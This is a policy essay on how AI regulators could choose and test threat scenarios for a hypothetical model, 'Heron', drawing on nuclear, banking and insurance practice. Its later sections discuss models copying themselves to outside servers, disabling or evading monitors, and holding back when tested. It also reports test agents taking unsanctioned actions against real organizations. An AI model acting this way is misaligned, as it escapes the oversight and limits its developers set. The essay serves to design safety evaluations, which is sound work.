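Saboteurs, unlike equipment failures, can target a plant's weak points, so American regulators base security requirements on a **design-basis threat**, which describes the attackers that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. The NRC requires plants to prepare for well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and to die, and who may have automatic weapons, explosives, a vehicle bomb and help from an employee. Plants must also prepare for cyberattacks. The NRC gives plants more precise details but withholds them from the public.

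The regulator specifies the attackers but lets them plan much of the attack. At least once every three years, a mock attack force tries to reach and disable equipment that the reactor needs, and the guards try to stop it. The attackers tailor their plan to the plant, so they can exploit a badly placed fence or a predictable patrol. A fixed list of fences to inspect would miss some of these weaknesses.

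This is closer to AI misuse than a broken pipe is. A regulator could specify a person with three months, $10,000 and no laboratory training, and let testers using Heron look for any route to the toxin. Every developer would then have to plan for the same person, whereas the European Commission's code lets each developer choose its own.

A regulator that prescribes a threat has to decide how strong an attacker to assume. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear plants to defend against a "design basis threat", which doesn't include attacks by a foreign state. When the commission revised the threat in 2007, it also left out deliberate crashes by large aircraft, because it considered defense against them the government's job. A plausible attack can therefore fall outside the design basis threat because private guards can't reasonably be expected to stop it. An AI regulator would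 have to make the same kind of choice about foreign intelligence services, which may be the attackers a developer most needs to worry about.

The comparison has limits. A plant's guards know which building they are defending, whereas someone using Heron can choose among thousands of water companies to attack. And a mock attack tests the defense, so it is comparable to testing whether someone can get past Heron's safeguards, not what Heron could do without them.

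### A recession for every bank

Banks use probabilities every day. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a portfolio with a one-day 95% value-at-risk of $1 million, so it should lose no more than that on 95% of days. In a year of 250 trading days, the bank should expect a bigger loss on about 12 of them, but value-at-risk does not measure how much bigger. Banks can also calculate the average loss on those days, but this requires a good model of rare events.

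Supervisors therefore add **stress tests**, which estimate how banks would fare in fixed scenarios that are severe but plausible, such as a deep recession. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, publishes principles for these tests. In the main American test, the Federal Reserve specifies the path of the economy, including unemployment, house prices and interest rates. It then uses its own models to estimate each large bank's losses and remaining capital over nine quarters. How much of those models it should disclose is disputed.

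The Federal Reserve has based its definition of "severe but plausible" on past recessions. Under its guidelines, unemployment in the severe scenario normally rises by three to five percentage points, and to at least 10%. The minimum keeps the test hard when unemployment starts low and a four-point rise would produce a fairly mild recession. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment peaked at 10%, house prices fell by 33% and commercial property prices fell by 30%.

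The test determines how much capital each bank must hold, not just whether it passes. Suppose a bank's capital falls from 12% of its risk-weighted assets to 8.5% in the scenario. Leaving aside dividends, the bank must hold a buffer of 3.5 points on top of the ordinary minimum of 4.5%, or 8% in total. A bank that loses more in the same scenario must hold more. An AI regulator could similarly require stronger safeguards for a model that does better at attacking the pumps, without having to make release depend on a single cutoff. But while a bank can count its capital, the regulator would first need evidence of how much protection each safeguard adds.

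A scenario based on past recessions can miss the next crisis. American unemployment rose above 14% in April 2020, while the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for that year assumed a peak of 10%. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after interest rates had risen sharply, but the Federal Reserve's severe scenarios in the preceding years had assumed very low or falling short-term rates. The bank was not yet subject to the test. Even if it had been, its supervisors would have learned little about its largest problem from a test built around low rates. An AI regulator would find it even harder to choose a severe but plausible scenario, because it has no series of past catastrophes to draw on.

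A **reverse stress test** starts from a bank's failure and works back to its causes. The bank describes the point at which it could no longer carry on business, for example because its depositors have left. It then looks for events that could cause this, judges how likely they are and decides whether to act on them. British regulators have required these tests since 2010. The exercise combines a fixed outcome, prescribed by the regulator, with the bank's open-ended search for causes.

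A regulator could give Heron's developer a similar scenario, in which Heron has helped an attacker stop a large city's water pumps for a week. The developer's staff would have to explain how the attacker got into the network, which might lead them to examine passwords and the help desk. Touzet and colleagues describe backward chaining, a proposed technique for AI that also starts from a harm and looks for its causes.

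The exercise depends on the imagination of the people doing it, and a developer's staff might stop at the first convincing scenario. It is also easier for a bank, which starts from a single outcome, its own financial failure. An AI developer would need to start from many different harms, mostly to other people, and somebody would have to choose them.

### A car bomb in Atlanta

The US Treasury oversees a program under which the government shares the cost of large terrorist attacks with insurers. In its 2024 data call, a compulsory request for information, it gave larger insurers a scenario describing a kind of attack that has never happened in Atlanta. At 11 a.m. on Tuesday, September 19, 2023, a car bomb explodes at a named intersection in the city and scatters radioactive cesium. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025), which proposes a similar approach to AI catastrophes, quotes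 the scenario.

The Treasury specifies the coordinates, the amounts of explosive and cesium, and the wind. The blast contaminates an area within 200 meters of the car, and the wind carries the cesium about 10 kilometers to the northeast, across a quarter-circle bounded by named neighborhoods. Each insurer then estimates losses within that zone from property damage, business interruption, and workers' compensation. For workers' compensation, it can assume that every insured employee in the zone incurs only medical costs.

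An insurer might have covered an office tower near the intersection, forty shops further out and the employees of a hospital. The scenario's date had already passed when the request went out, so the insurer could presumably look up which policies had been in force that day. It would estimate the damage and cleaning costs for each building, the income lost while the shops stayed closed, and the medical bills. Because all the insurers work from the same explosion and the same wind, the Treasury can add up their estimates, which would not give a meaningful total if each insurer had chosen its own explosion.

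In the quoted request, the Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from the attack, but not how likely it is. Insurers have no special knowledge of terrorists' plans, but they know what they have insured. By fixing the event, the Treasury can get a useful estimate without first settling the attack's probability, which insurers can't provide. The estimate alone isn't enough to decide how much the government should spend to prevent such an attack, since that also depends on the probability.

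The result also applies to only one bomb. An insurer with no business in Atlanta could truthfully report a loss of zero, even if the same bomb in Chicago would ruin it. A different wind direction could change the figures almost as much. Precise scenarios make the answers comparable but narrow, and the usual remedy is to run more scenarios.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, want the Treasury's insurance office to commission AI catastrophe scenarios within the same program. They recommend the same for Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers, and for the Lloyd's insurance market. They worry in particular about many policyholders suffering losses at once, because three companies provide the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments. A scenario could specify that one widely used model starts deleting its customers'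 files on a given morning. Each insurer could then count its affected policyholders, if it knew which models they used.

This would test the insurers' exposure. It wouldn't show whether the model could behave that way, just as the Atlanta exercise doesn't test whether anyone could obtain the cesium.

### Does a fixed list work for AI?

Touzet and colleagues compared five industries and found that each combined fixed requirements with probabilistic analysis, though in very different proportions.

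| Industry | Fixed requirement or method | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear power** | Plants must withstand design-basis accidents | Operators estimate the frequency of core damage and releases |
| **Aviation** | Aircraft must climb safely after an engine fails at the worst point of takeoff | Manufacturers and airlines rate hazards by likelihood and severity |
| **Cybersecurity** | Analysts score the severity of known flaws, mostly ignoring how likely an attack is | Companies and insurers simulate yearly losses in money |
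| **Finance** | Banks undergo stress tests | Banks estimate losses at stated levels of confidence |
| **US Navy submarines** | Builders must supply verifiable evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Engineers estimate likelihood mainly for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

Cybersecurity fits this pattern least well, because a severity score describes a flaw rather than a scenario that a company must survive. A survey of five industries also can't prove that the combination made them safer. But the submarine program shows that probabilities need not always come first. It doesn't accept them as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them the way an inspector can verify a weld.

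Touzet and colleagues also want AI regulation to combine the two approaches, with firm guarantees against the most severe harms. They doubt that a finite list of accidents can provide those guarantees, for three reasons. General-purpose models can do so many things, including things nobody expected, that a complete and stable list is extremely hard to draw up. Models can also find ways around safety rules. And some catastrophes, such as loss of control, can't be tested directly, because nobody knows exactly which observable behavior would indicate the danger. They therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved, but that research is far from producing anything Heron's developer could use this spring.

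A regulator can't test loss of control directly, because it can't stage a real catastrophe, but it can check whether Heron tries to copy itself to an outside server. If Heron doesn't, the danger could still appear in another form, so one such test doesn't prove that people will keep control of a model. This limit matters little for the toxin or the water pumps, where the harm is much easier to describe. Some milder incidents, such as the unsanctioned attack by Mythos 5 that AISI examined, also provide real evidence about loss of control.

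Models' ability to get around rules is a more serious problem, because it affects even a short list of well-understood scenarios. Unlike a pump, a model may recognize a test and hold back, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety for Heron than for a reactor. A bad result is still informative. If Heron shuts down the pumps in a realistic simulation, the regulator learns that it can do so and could reasonably delay the release. Open-ended evaluation has the same weakness, since a model can also hold back when testers have no list.

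A complete list of scenarios is difficult to write, but an incomplete one can still serve as a minimum. Incompleteness would be a decisive objection if a law said that any model passing three tests was safe. Nuclear regulators kept their incomplete lists as a minimum and added other analysis. An AI regulator can likewise require every developer to test an attack on water pumps without claiming that this covers other attacks.

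Even a minimum set of required tests draws money and attention away from other dangers. Before the Reactor Safety Study, engineers spent much of their effort on large pipe breaks and too little on small ones. A developer with three compulsory scenarios and a release deadline would similarly be tempted to focus on those scenarios and neglect the rest. The regulator can limit this by requiring few enough tests that developers have time for other work, and by requiring them to spend some of that time searching for dangers outside the list.

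## Choosing which threat scenarios go on the list

A regulator can prescribe only a handful of the hundreds of scenarios that experts could propose. It can choose them in six steps:

1. Gather candidates.
2. Describe each candidate by its actor, target, method and harm.
3. Merge duplicates.
4. Rank the candidates.
5. Check the highest-ranked ones for gaps.
6. Decide how much detail to fix.

SaferAI has published a list of nine cyberattack scenarios, which it uses to estimate how much damage AI adds, and Meta has published the scenarios it tests its own models against.

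### Gathering candidates

A regulator can build candidate scenarios from their parts or work back from the harm it fears. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach. It combines attackers, targets and types of attack, using existing classifications so that others can repeat the exercise. The attackers fall into five levels defined by the research institute RAND, from hobbyist hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets come from American and British government lists of critical sectors, such as energy and healthcare, and the types of attack come from a study of real incidents. This gives 560 combinations, which is consistent with multiplying five attacker levels by the 16 American sectors and seven types of attack.

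The grid makes people consider combinations that might not occur to them, such as a foreign intelligence service attacking a hospital. But none of its 560 combinations includes a type of attack that isn't among the seven. The types can also be too narrow. When the team applied the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), they found that phishing, one of the seven, was only a step in a longer attack. They worked with cybersecurity experts to define whole attacks instead, such as breaking into a company, stealing its files and demanding a ransom.

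Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, works backwards from eight catastrophic outcomes in three areas: cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. For each outcome, experts look for ways a model could help cause it, which gives twelve threat scenarios. For example, one outcome is that AI finds and exploits critical unknown flaws in popular software, causing mass casualties or large financial losses. In the matching scenario, the flaws would take a team of human experts at least a month to find, and AI makes the job much cheaper or faster. Meta then identifies the abilities a model would need, in this case finding and exploiting flaws in complex real-world code, and designs tests for them.

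Meta prefers to start from outcomes because they change less than models do. People will want to prevent a mass poisoning whatever next year's models can do. Working backwards from outcomes can also identify kinds of catastrophe that have never happened, which a study of past incidents cannot. But like reverse stress testing at banks, this method depends heavily on the imagination of the people doing it, and nobody looks for routes to an outcome that isn't on the list.

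Gathering candidate scenarios takes little work compared with testing them, so a regulator can draw on several sources, including intelligence agencies and water companies.

### Describing and merging them

A proposal such as "AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure" is too vague to rank. The regulator has to turn it into a specific scenario, such as a programmer at a water company (actor) moving through the company's network from his own desk (method), reaching the pumps (target) and leaving a city without water for a day (harm).

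Murray and colleagues considered two more fields, the attacker's intent and the strength of the target's defenses, but dropped both because the other fields largely determined them. For simplicity, they also measured all harm in dollars, although an attack on infrastructure can kill people. A regulator should record deaths and injuries separately, because otherwise a fraud that cost $10 million would outrank an attack that killed three people and damaged little property.

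The form's actor field should also accept Heron itself, or an employee who makes a mistake. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) points out that the term "threat modeling" implies a threat actor, but some AI risks have no clear one.

A regulator can treat two candidate scenarios as duplicates if the same test and the same safeguards would work for both. A programmer at a gas company could probably share an entry with the one at the water company. An outsider attacking the same pumps would need a separate entry, because his attack has more steps.

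SaferAI also removed very similar scenarios but deliberately kept two pairs. One pair covers ransomware attacks on a small and a large company, and the other covers sabotage at a small and a large industrial facility. Comparing the scenarios within each pair can show whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger, better-defended targets. A regulator could get much of this benefit from a single entry by having developers test the small facility first, and the large one only if the model succeeds.

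### Ranking what is left

SaferAI cut down its 560 combinations in two rounds. In the first, the team favored attacks that historical data showed to be common and dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking a well-guarded defense target. The second round concerned AI. The team looked for scenarios in which the abilities expected to matter most would help the attacker, in which AI would let the attacker do the same thing far more often, or in which AI would make a previously impossible attack possible. Four cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds helped to refine the list over several rounds. Nine scenarios survived:

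| Attacker's level | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| **1 (hobbyists)** | Tricking companies with fraudulent emails |
| **2** | Stealing data with purchased passwords; breaking in with phishing and password-stealing software |
| **3** | Flooding a company's website with traffic; ransomware at a small company; ransomware at a large company |
| **4** | Sabotage at a small infrastructure facility; sabotage at a large one |
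| **5 (the most capable states)** | Espionage with malware that keeps changing its form |

These principles can conflict, because there is no historical data on novel attacks. Murray and colleagues mostly followed the data but added a few novel elements for diversity. They mention that AI could overwhelm previously adequate defenses, such as those of banks or electrical grids, with the number and variety of its attacks.

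Experts can also be wrong about where AI will help. Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, but their models showed added risk from the AI of 2025 in only seven of the nine. They found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped skilled or unskilled attackers more, so a regulator can't safely limit the list to scenarios involving only hobbyists or only spies. These results are tentative. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, language models playing experts supplied estimates for all nine, and the team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. AI has also improved a great deal since then.

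The team tested one of its expert reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he had to review, along with the reasoning behind them, and he objected to all three. The test did not cover the choice of scenarios. A regulator could test that by deleting an important scenario from its draft list and seeing whether any of its experts point out that it is missing. If none do, the regulator has little reason to rely on their approval of the rest.

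The order also depends on what the regulator counts. SaferAI calculates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage from each success. Here are two candidates with invented numbers:

| | Email fraud | Pump sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers** | 200 | 2 |
| **Attempts per attacker per year** | 2 | 1 |
| **Chance of success without Heron** | 5% | 1% |
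| **Chance of success with Heron** | 10% | 1.5% |
| **Damage per success** | $1 million | $5 billion |
| **Expected yearly damage without Heron** | $20 million | $100 million |
| **Damage Heron adds** | $20 million | $50 million |

A regulator that ranks threats by the ratio of uplift would put fraud first, because Heron doubles the success rate of fraud but raises the rate for sabotage by only half. Ranking by added damage puts sabotage first, and this is usually the better measure because it reflects what people stand to lose. But the estimate of added damage is much less certain for sabotage than for fraud. If the chance of successful sabotage were actually 0.2% without Heron and 0.3% with it, Heron would add only $10 million in damage, and sabotage would rank below fraud. A regulator could avoid relying on this comparison by ranking common and rare attacks separately and taking the top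 few from each list.

### Checking for gaps

A list can consist entirely of high-ranking scenarios that resemble one another. Chin describes AI risks along seven dimensions, and although Chin's aim is to understand risks and find countermeasures, a regulator can use the same dimensions to check a list for gaps. Applied to Heron's three scenarios, they give this result:

| Dimension | Possibilities | Toxin, water pumps and escape to an outside server |
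|---|---|---|
| **Intent** | Deliberate or accidental | Someone intends the harm in the toxin and pump scenarios |
| **Competency** | The model succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful | Success in all three |
| **Entity** | Humans, AI or both | Humans using AI in two, AI alone in the escape |
| **Polarity** | One AI system, or several interacting | One in all three |
| **Linearity** | A chain of steps, or feedback and cascading failures | A chain in all three |
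| **Reach** | Harm to those involved, or to outsiders as well | Outsiders in the pump scenario, and possibly in the others |
| **Order** | A direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect | Direct in all three |

The table has no scenario in which Heron does its job badly. One new candidate could be that Heron controls the chlorine at a waterworks and misreads a faulty sensor. Another could be that thirty electricity suppliers use Heron to manage demand, and when prices jump, all thirty copies cut power to the same region's pumps, although each copy alone would have done little harm.

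The dimensions allow 192 combinations, most of which aren't worth testing, so new candidates still have to go through the ranking. A good score on these dimensions doesn't mean a list covers most of the risk, since one minor scenario could fill several gaps.

People may disagree about how to label a scenario. Chin classifies the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved in the activity. But most victims of a chemical attack would be bystanders, so another assessor could reasonably choose the opposite label. The regulator should write down examples for each label and have two people label each scenario independently.

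### How much detail to fix

Murray and colleagues explain that breaking a scenario into small steps makes each step easier for experts to estimate, can allow a step to be matched to a particular test, and shows which steps hold attackers back. But a more detailed scenario also leaves out other routes. Experts who estimate whether a state's hackers can get into a network draw on everything they know about how the hackers might do it. If the question is whether the hackers can get in with a fake invoice, the experts have to ignore what they know about other methods.

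Murray and colleagues decided against modeling an attack on one typical company network because AI might help attackers much more on some networks than on others. They also described the most advanced attackers' methods only in broad terms, since these methods are often unknown or vary widely.

A regulator should specify the details that make an attack easier or harder, such as the attacker's skill, budget and starting access and the quality of the target's defenses. It can usually leave the attack route unspecified. If it prescribes the route too, it gets a result as narrow as the one from the US Treasury's car bomb in Atlanta.

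Small changes in these details can make a large difference. In the first version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, one scenario involved breaking into a fully patched corporate network protected by best security practices. In the current version, the target has security typical for its kind. A model that can't break into the best-defended networks might still break into ordinary ones, so the new scenario should give earlier warning.

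### What companies put on their lists

Companies rarely explain how they chose their threat scenarios, which is a drawback for a regulator that might copy their lists to save time. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks on risk modeling, meaning how well they set out the ways that risks could lead to harm. Meta scored highest, at 41%, because it published a scenario for each catastrophic outcome. xAI, which listed five concrete steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, scored 31%. The other ten scored between 4% and 29%.

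None of the twelve companies published probability or severity scores for its risk models, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies chose their scenarios because they were the most dangerous. Most also failed to explain what they had left out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% on this. All twelve scored 10% or less on having a process for finding new kinds of risk.

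These grades have limits. SaferAI graded what the frameworks promise, not how well the companies carry it out, against an ideal based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It also has a stake in risk modeling, which it develops, and it helped G42 write its framework. Meta and Anthropic have since replaced the frameworks it graded. Meta now commits to regular exercises to anticipate catastrophic risks, including workshops to identify new outcomes, which might earn it a better grade for finding new risks.

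The missing explanations matter more than the exact grades. A developer can correct its own list, but a regulator imposes its list on every developer it oversees. The regulator should therefore publish its reasons for including each scenario and for rejecting each serious candidate, so that outsiders can challenge the choice.

### How much risk an incomplete list leaves

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenarios on the list account for 70% of the total risk from Heron, and that safeguards cut this part by 90%. Of every 100 units of risk, the safeguards reduce the 70 on the list to 7 and leave the other 30 unchanged. That leaves 37% of the original risk, and 81% of what remains (30 of 37 units) comes from scenarios not on the list.

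In general, if the list covers a share $c$ of the risk and safeguards cut that part by a share $s$, then

$$\text{risk remaining} = 1 - cs, \qquad \text{share of it off the list} = \frac{1-c}{1-cs}$$

The regulator doesn't know the coverage. With the same 90% cut, the result could be any of these:

| Coverage | Risk remaining | Share of it off the list |
|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 73% | 96% |
| **50%** | 55% | 91% |
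| **70%** | 37% | 81% |
| **90%** | 19% | 53% |
| **95%** | 14.5% | 34% |

For every row, the developer's test report would correctly show the same 90% reduction in the listed risks, but almost any level of danger could remain.

Coverage also determines whether the developer should next improve its safeguards or search for unlisted threats. Suppose it has the resources for only one. Better safeguards would cut the listed risk by 99% instead of 90%, while a search would find half of the unlisted risk and let the developer cut that half by 90%. If coverage is 70%, better safeguards would reduce the remaining risk from 37% to about 31%, and the search would reduce it to 23.5%. If coverage is 95%, better safeguards would reduce it from 14.5% to about 6%, and the search only to about 12%.

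With these numbers, the two options are equally good when coverage is about 83%. A regulator that believes coverage is between 50% and 80% can therefore order the search without knowing the exact figure. If its estimate runs from 60% to 95%, it can't tell which option is better. A short search would then be a sensible first step, because finding nothing serious would be some evidence that coverage is high.

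The calculation assumes that safeguards affect only the listed scenarios. In practice, a filter that stops Heron from writing malware for the water-company attack would probably stop some unlisted attacks too. If it cut the unlisted risk by 30%, the total remaining in the 70% example would fall from 37% to 28%. But attackers can also switch to unlisted attacks. If that restored a third of the 63 percentage points of risk that the safeguards removed, the total would rise from 37% to 58%. This problem is worse for misuse than for accidents, because accidents involve no attacker who can switch.

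A regulator can roughly estimate how many scenarios it has missed by having two teams draw up lists separately. Suppose the first team names 20 scenarios and the second names 25, with 10 appearing on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If its 25 scenarios are also half of all possible scenarios, the total is 50. The teams have named 35 different scenarios between them, so about 15 are missing. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

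This method estimates the number of missing scenarios, not how dangerous they are. The estimate is also likely to be too low. Two teams of security experts who went to the same conferences will think of many of the same attacks, and the large overlap will make it seem that they have found nearly everything. One of the teams should include people from other fields, such as someone who has run a help desk.

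### How the choice goes wrong

**Vivid events take up too much of the list.** If a ransomware attack closes several hospitals a month before the experts meet, they will probably want three scenarios about hospitals. The regulator can reduce this effect by fixing its ranking rules beforehand and having experts score the candidates alone before they discuss them. Murray and colleagues use such a procedure to estimate probabilities, with experts answering individually, discussing their answers and then revising them. Scoring alone first keeps one person's story from dominating the discussion, but it doesn't help much if everyone has read the same news. The regulator also shouldn't ignore the attack, which may be evidence that hospitals are in more danger than experts had thought.

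**A scenario gets on the list because a test for it exists.** Meta includes a catastrophic outcome only if it can define at least one scenario for it that it can simulate. This ties its decisions to evidence but excludes dangers that are hard to test. Meta lists a model copying itself out of its developer's control among the threats that need more research, so one of Heron's three scenarios would not make Meta's main list. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, also left autonomy and self-replication out of its framework, saying the research was immature.

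The list then guides what developers test. Meta, for example, used the three areas in its framework when it evaluated its model Muse Spark 1.1 for catastrophic risks. Some exclusions are well justified. Meta argues that the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the material, which a model's advice does little to make easier. But the lack of a good test for a scenario doesn't indicate how dangerous it is, and is a reason to develop a test rather than leave the scenario out.

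A regulator can avoid this mistake by choosing scenarios before it looks at the available tests. SaferAI kept fraudulent emails on its list although it had no suitable benchmark for social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access. It used tests of hacking skill instead and acknowledged that they were a weak substitute. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that Heron could talk a help desk into resetting a password. If no reasonable substitute exists, the regulator can require developers to report what they know about the scenario and to fund work on a test, but it won't get a result it can compare or enforce.

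**Developers push for easy scenarios.** A developer knows roughly which tests its next model will pass. It could call for a scenario in which the water company has excellent defenses, fairly sure that Heron would fail to get in. It could say that anything else would be unrealistic, and its engineers might believe that.

SaferAI's study reports that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded those thresholds, and in August it removed them from the final version. This doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of the results, and a company changing its own policy isn't lobbying. Still, the case suggests that regulators should be careful, because a developer has the same interest in a regulator's thresholds as in its own.

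The regulator could let developers comment on whether a test is feasible, but have people who don't sell models choose the attacker and target. It could ask a water company inspector, for example, how good these companies' defenses usually are. The regulator should publish developers' comments and its replies. It can't exclude developers altogether, because they may know about dangerous abilities before anyone else does. Many independent experts also have past or present ties to developers.

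**Company policies cover misuse more often than accidents or loss of control.** In METR's December 2025 comparison, all twelve policies covered some form of malicious use. Only eight covered loss of control, autonomy or the automation of AI research, which can weaken people's control over AI development. Meta's policy was one of the other four, and has since added loss of control. The policies hardly mention accidents, such as a model misreading a sensor at a waterworks.

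The selection procedure favors misuse scenarios. For a criminal attack on a bank, the actor and target are easy to specify, there are data on how often such attacks happen, and the criminal's chances of success can be compared with and without AI. Murray and colleagues point out that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline, because they cannot happen without AI.

Meta partly solves this problem by looking at how the means of control could fail, rather than trying to list every disaster an uncontrolled model could cause. In two of its scenarios, people can no longer judge a model's safety before release, because development moves too fast for testing or because the model behaves differently in tests. In two others, they can no longer monitor the model in use, because it disables the monitoring or learns to avoid it. Testers can check whether Heron tries to switch off a monitor even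 if they don't know what it would do afterwards.

A regulator could reserve places on the list for accidents and loss of control, such as one scenario of each kind on a list of six. The number of reserved places would be arbitrary, and the reserved scenarios might turn out to be less dangerous than the ones they replaced. But without reserved places, a list ranked by past attacks would be unlikely to include either kind.

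Slow harms are harder to include on the list. Meta's framework excludes outcomes that unfold gradually or that people could remedy, and Meta deals with them separately. One slow harm is gradual loss of control, which Chin treats as a separate catastrophic risk. If a water company relies on Heron for ten years, its engineers may forget how to run the pumps themselves. A test before release can't detect this loss of skill, so the regulator would have to watch the water companies, perhaps by checking every year whether the engineers can still run the pumps with Heron switched off.

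## Turning a threat scenario into a test with a result

Suppose the regulator's list includes the programmer at the water company. Evaluators can't stage his attack on real pumps, so they have to turn it into a task that Heron can attempt safely. They also have to decide what counts as success, how much success is too much, and whose unaided performance to compare it with. Any of these choices can reverse the test's result.

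### The step that stops him now

Security experts can split the attack into steps and estimate the programmer's chance of getting through each one without Heron, assuming he has completed the steps before it. With invented numbers, they might say:

| Step | Chance without Heron |
|---|---|
| **Work out which machines control the pumps** | 80% |
| **Get an account with more rights than his own** | 50% |
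| **Cross from the office network to the pump network** | 5% |
| **Stop the pumps and keep them stopped for a day** | 50% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives him a 1% chance of success, and the crossing is the main obstacle. If Heron made him certain to identify the right machines, his overall chance would rise only to 1.25%, whereas raising his chance of crossing from 5% to 25% would bring it to 5%. The regulator would therefore learn almost nothing about the danger to the pumps if Heron got a perfect score on a test of reading network diagrams.

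Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same idea as a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is made of whatever the actor can use to reach it, such as money, skill, materials and access, and AI can add missing rungs. The same help from Heron might take the programmer to the gate but leave a hobbyist in another country far below it, because the programmer already works inside the company. The height of a gate indicates how hard the harm is to cause, which may have little to do with how bad it is.

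Musheno wants evaluators to specify the harm and the actor, identify the bottleneck the model weakens, and measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. They should also report which physical obstacles and human interventions remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders. The remaining obstacles are easy to forget. If the city's reservoir holds two days' water, the programmer can stop the pumps for a day without anyone losing their supply, and no test of Heron would reveal that.

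The metaphor is more useful for choosing a test than for scoring one. A gate is either reached or not, but the programmer's chance of success may rise from 1% to 5%, and somebody still has to decide whether that makes the attack "feasible".

### Testing one step or the whole attack

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a Frontier Model Forum report on its member companies' practices, distinguishes two ways to test a scenario like this. A **bottleneck assessment** tests only the ability that experts think attackers lack. Heron's testers could build a small simulated network with an office side and a pump side, give Heron the account it needs, and see whether it gets from one side to the other. A **threat-simulation assessment** runs a substantial part of the attack from beginning to end. The testers could recruit programmers without security training, put them in a mock water company, and compare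 those with Heron to those without it.

Before either of these, developers often compare the new model's scores with those of a model they already consider safe, much as the European code's exemption for "similarly safe" models does. This comparison works for models well behind the frontier but is little help in judging a model that outscores all earlier ones.

A bottleneck assessment takes fewer resources, but it depends on the experts having found the right step. If Heron can't cross between the networks but can persuade the help desk to give out an engineer's password that works on both, the test would still clear Heron. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that testing models one at a time can miss attackers who combine them, for instance by using one model for ideas and another to plan how to carry them out.

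A threat simulation doesn't rely on a guess about bottlenecks, though the mock company needs a help desk if the testers want to catch attacks that go through one. The simulation may make an attack look easier than it is, because the organizers give participants a workplace, equipment and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker has to find for himself. If the model seems to make no difference, that may be because too few people took part. These studies are also so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically to assess the general level of danger, instead of for every new model.

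A regulator could use the simulation and the crossing test together. If the simulation showed that programmers begin to succeed only once a model can make the crossing in, say, a fifth of its attempts, developers could run the cheaper crossing test on each new model and compare the result with that figure. The comparison would be valid only while the crossing remained the main obstacle.

### Compared with whom, and with how much effort

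The Forum's advice on baselines covers the participants' expertise, time, incentives and access to outside resources. Access has become hard to settle because those resources now include other AI models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describe a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download. The model completed a whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

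If the programmers without Heron are allowed to use Kimi K3, Heron's measured uplift shrinks even though its capabilities haven't changed. Every developer could then say that its model adds little to what its rivals have released, while the total danger kept growing. A regulator could ask for two comparisons. Comparing Heron with the tools available today would show how much withholding it could reduce the danger, and comparing it with a fixed reference, such as web search without AI, would show how much danger AI has added in total.

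The Forum recommends matching the elicitation effort to what a realistic attacker could manage, and adding a margin because people find better ways to use a model in the months after its release.

The result of a network attack test depends heavily on how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model may process before the testers stop it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results on short tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps this limit so that it can compare models over time, but says it understates what they can do. For simulated network attacks it allows up to 100 million tokens, and models were still improving at that limit. A run of that length cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* At the same price per token, a test that stopped at 2.5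 million would represent an attacker who gave up after spending about two dollars.

Thorough elicitation can itself be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that in July 2026 its testers had switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed access to the open internet to see the most the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations, including the supply-chain attack by Mythos 5. Faulty instructions had led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its intended scope, though some misbehaved even with the right instructions. A regulator that demands full elicitation must therefore demand containment too. It should also have someone check that the task can be solved as intended, because a model that fails at a broken task will look safer than it is.

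### Where the pass criterion comes from

A rule that Heron may reach the pumps in no more than 5 of 100 attempts is a **capability threshold**, a limit on what the model can do before its developer has to add safeguards or stop. A **risk threshold** limits the likelihood and severity of the harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give examples from other industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year.

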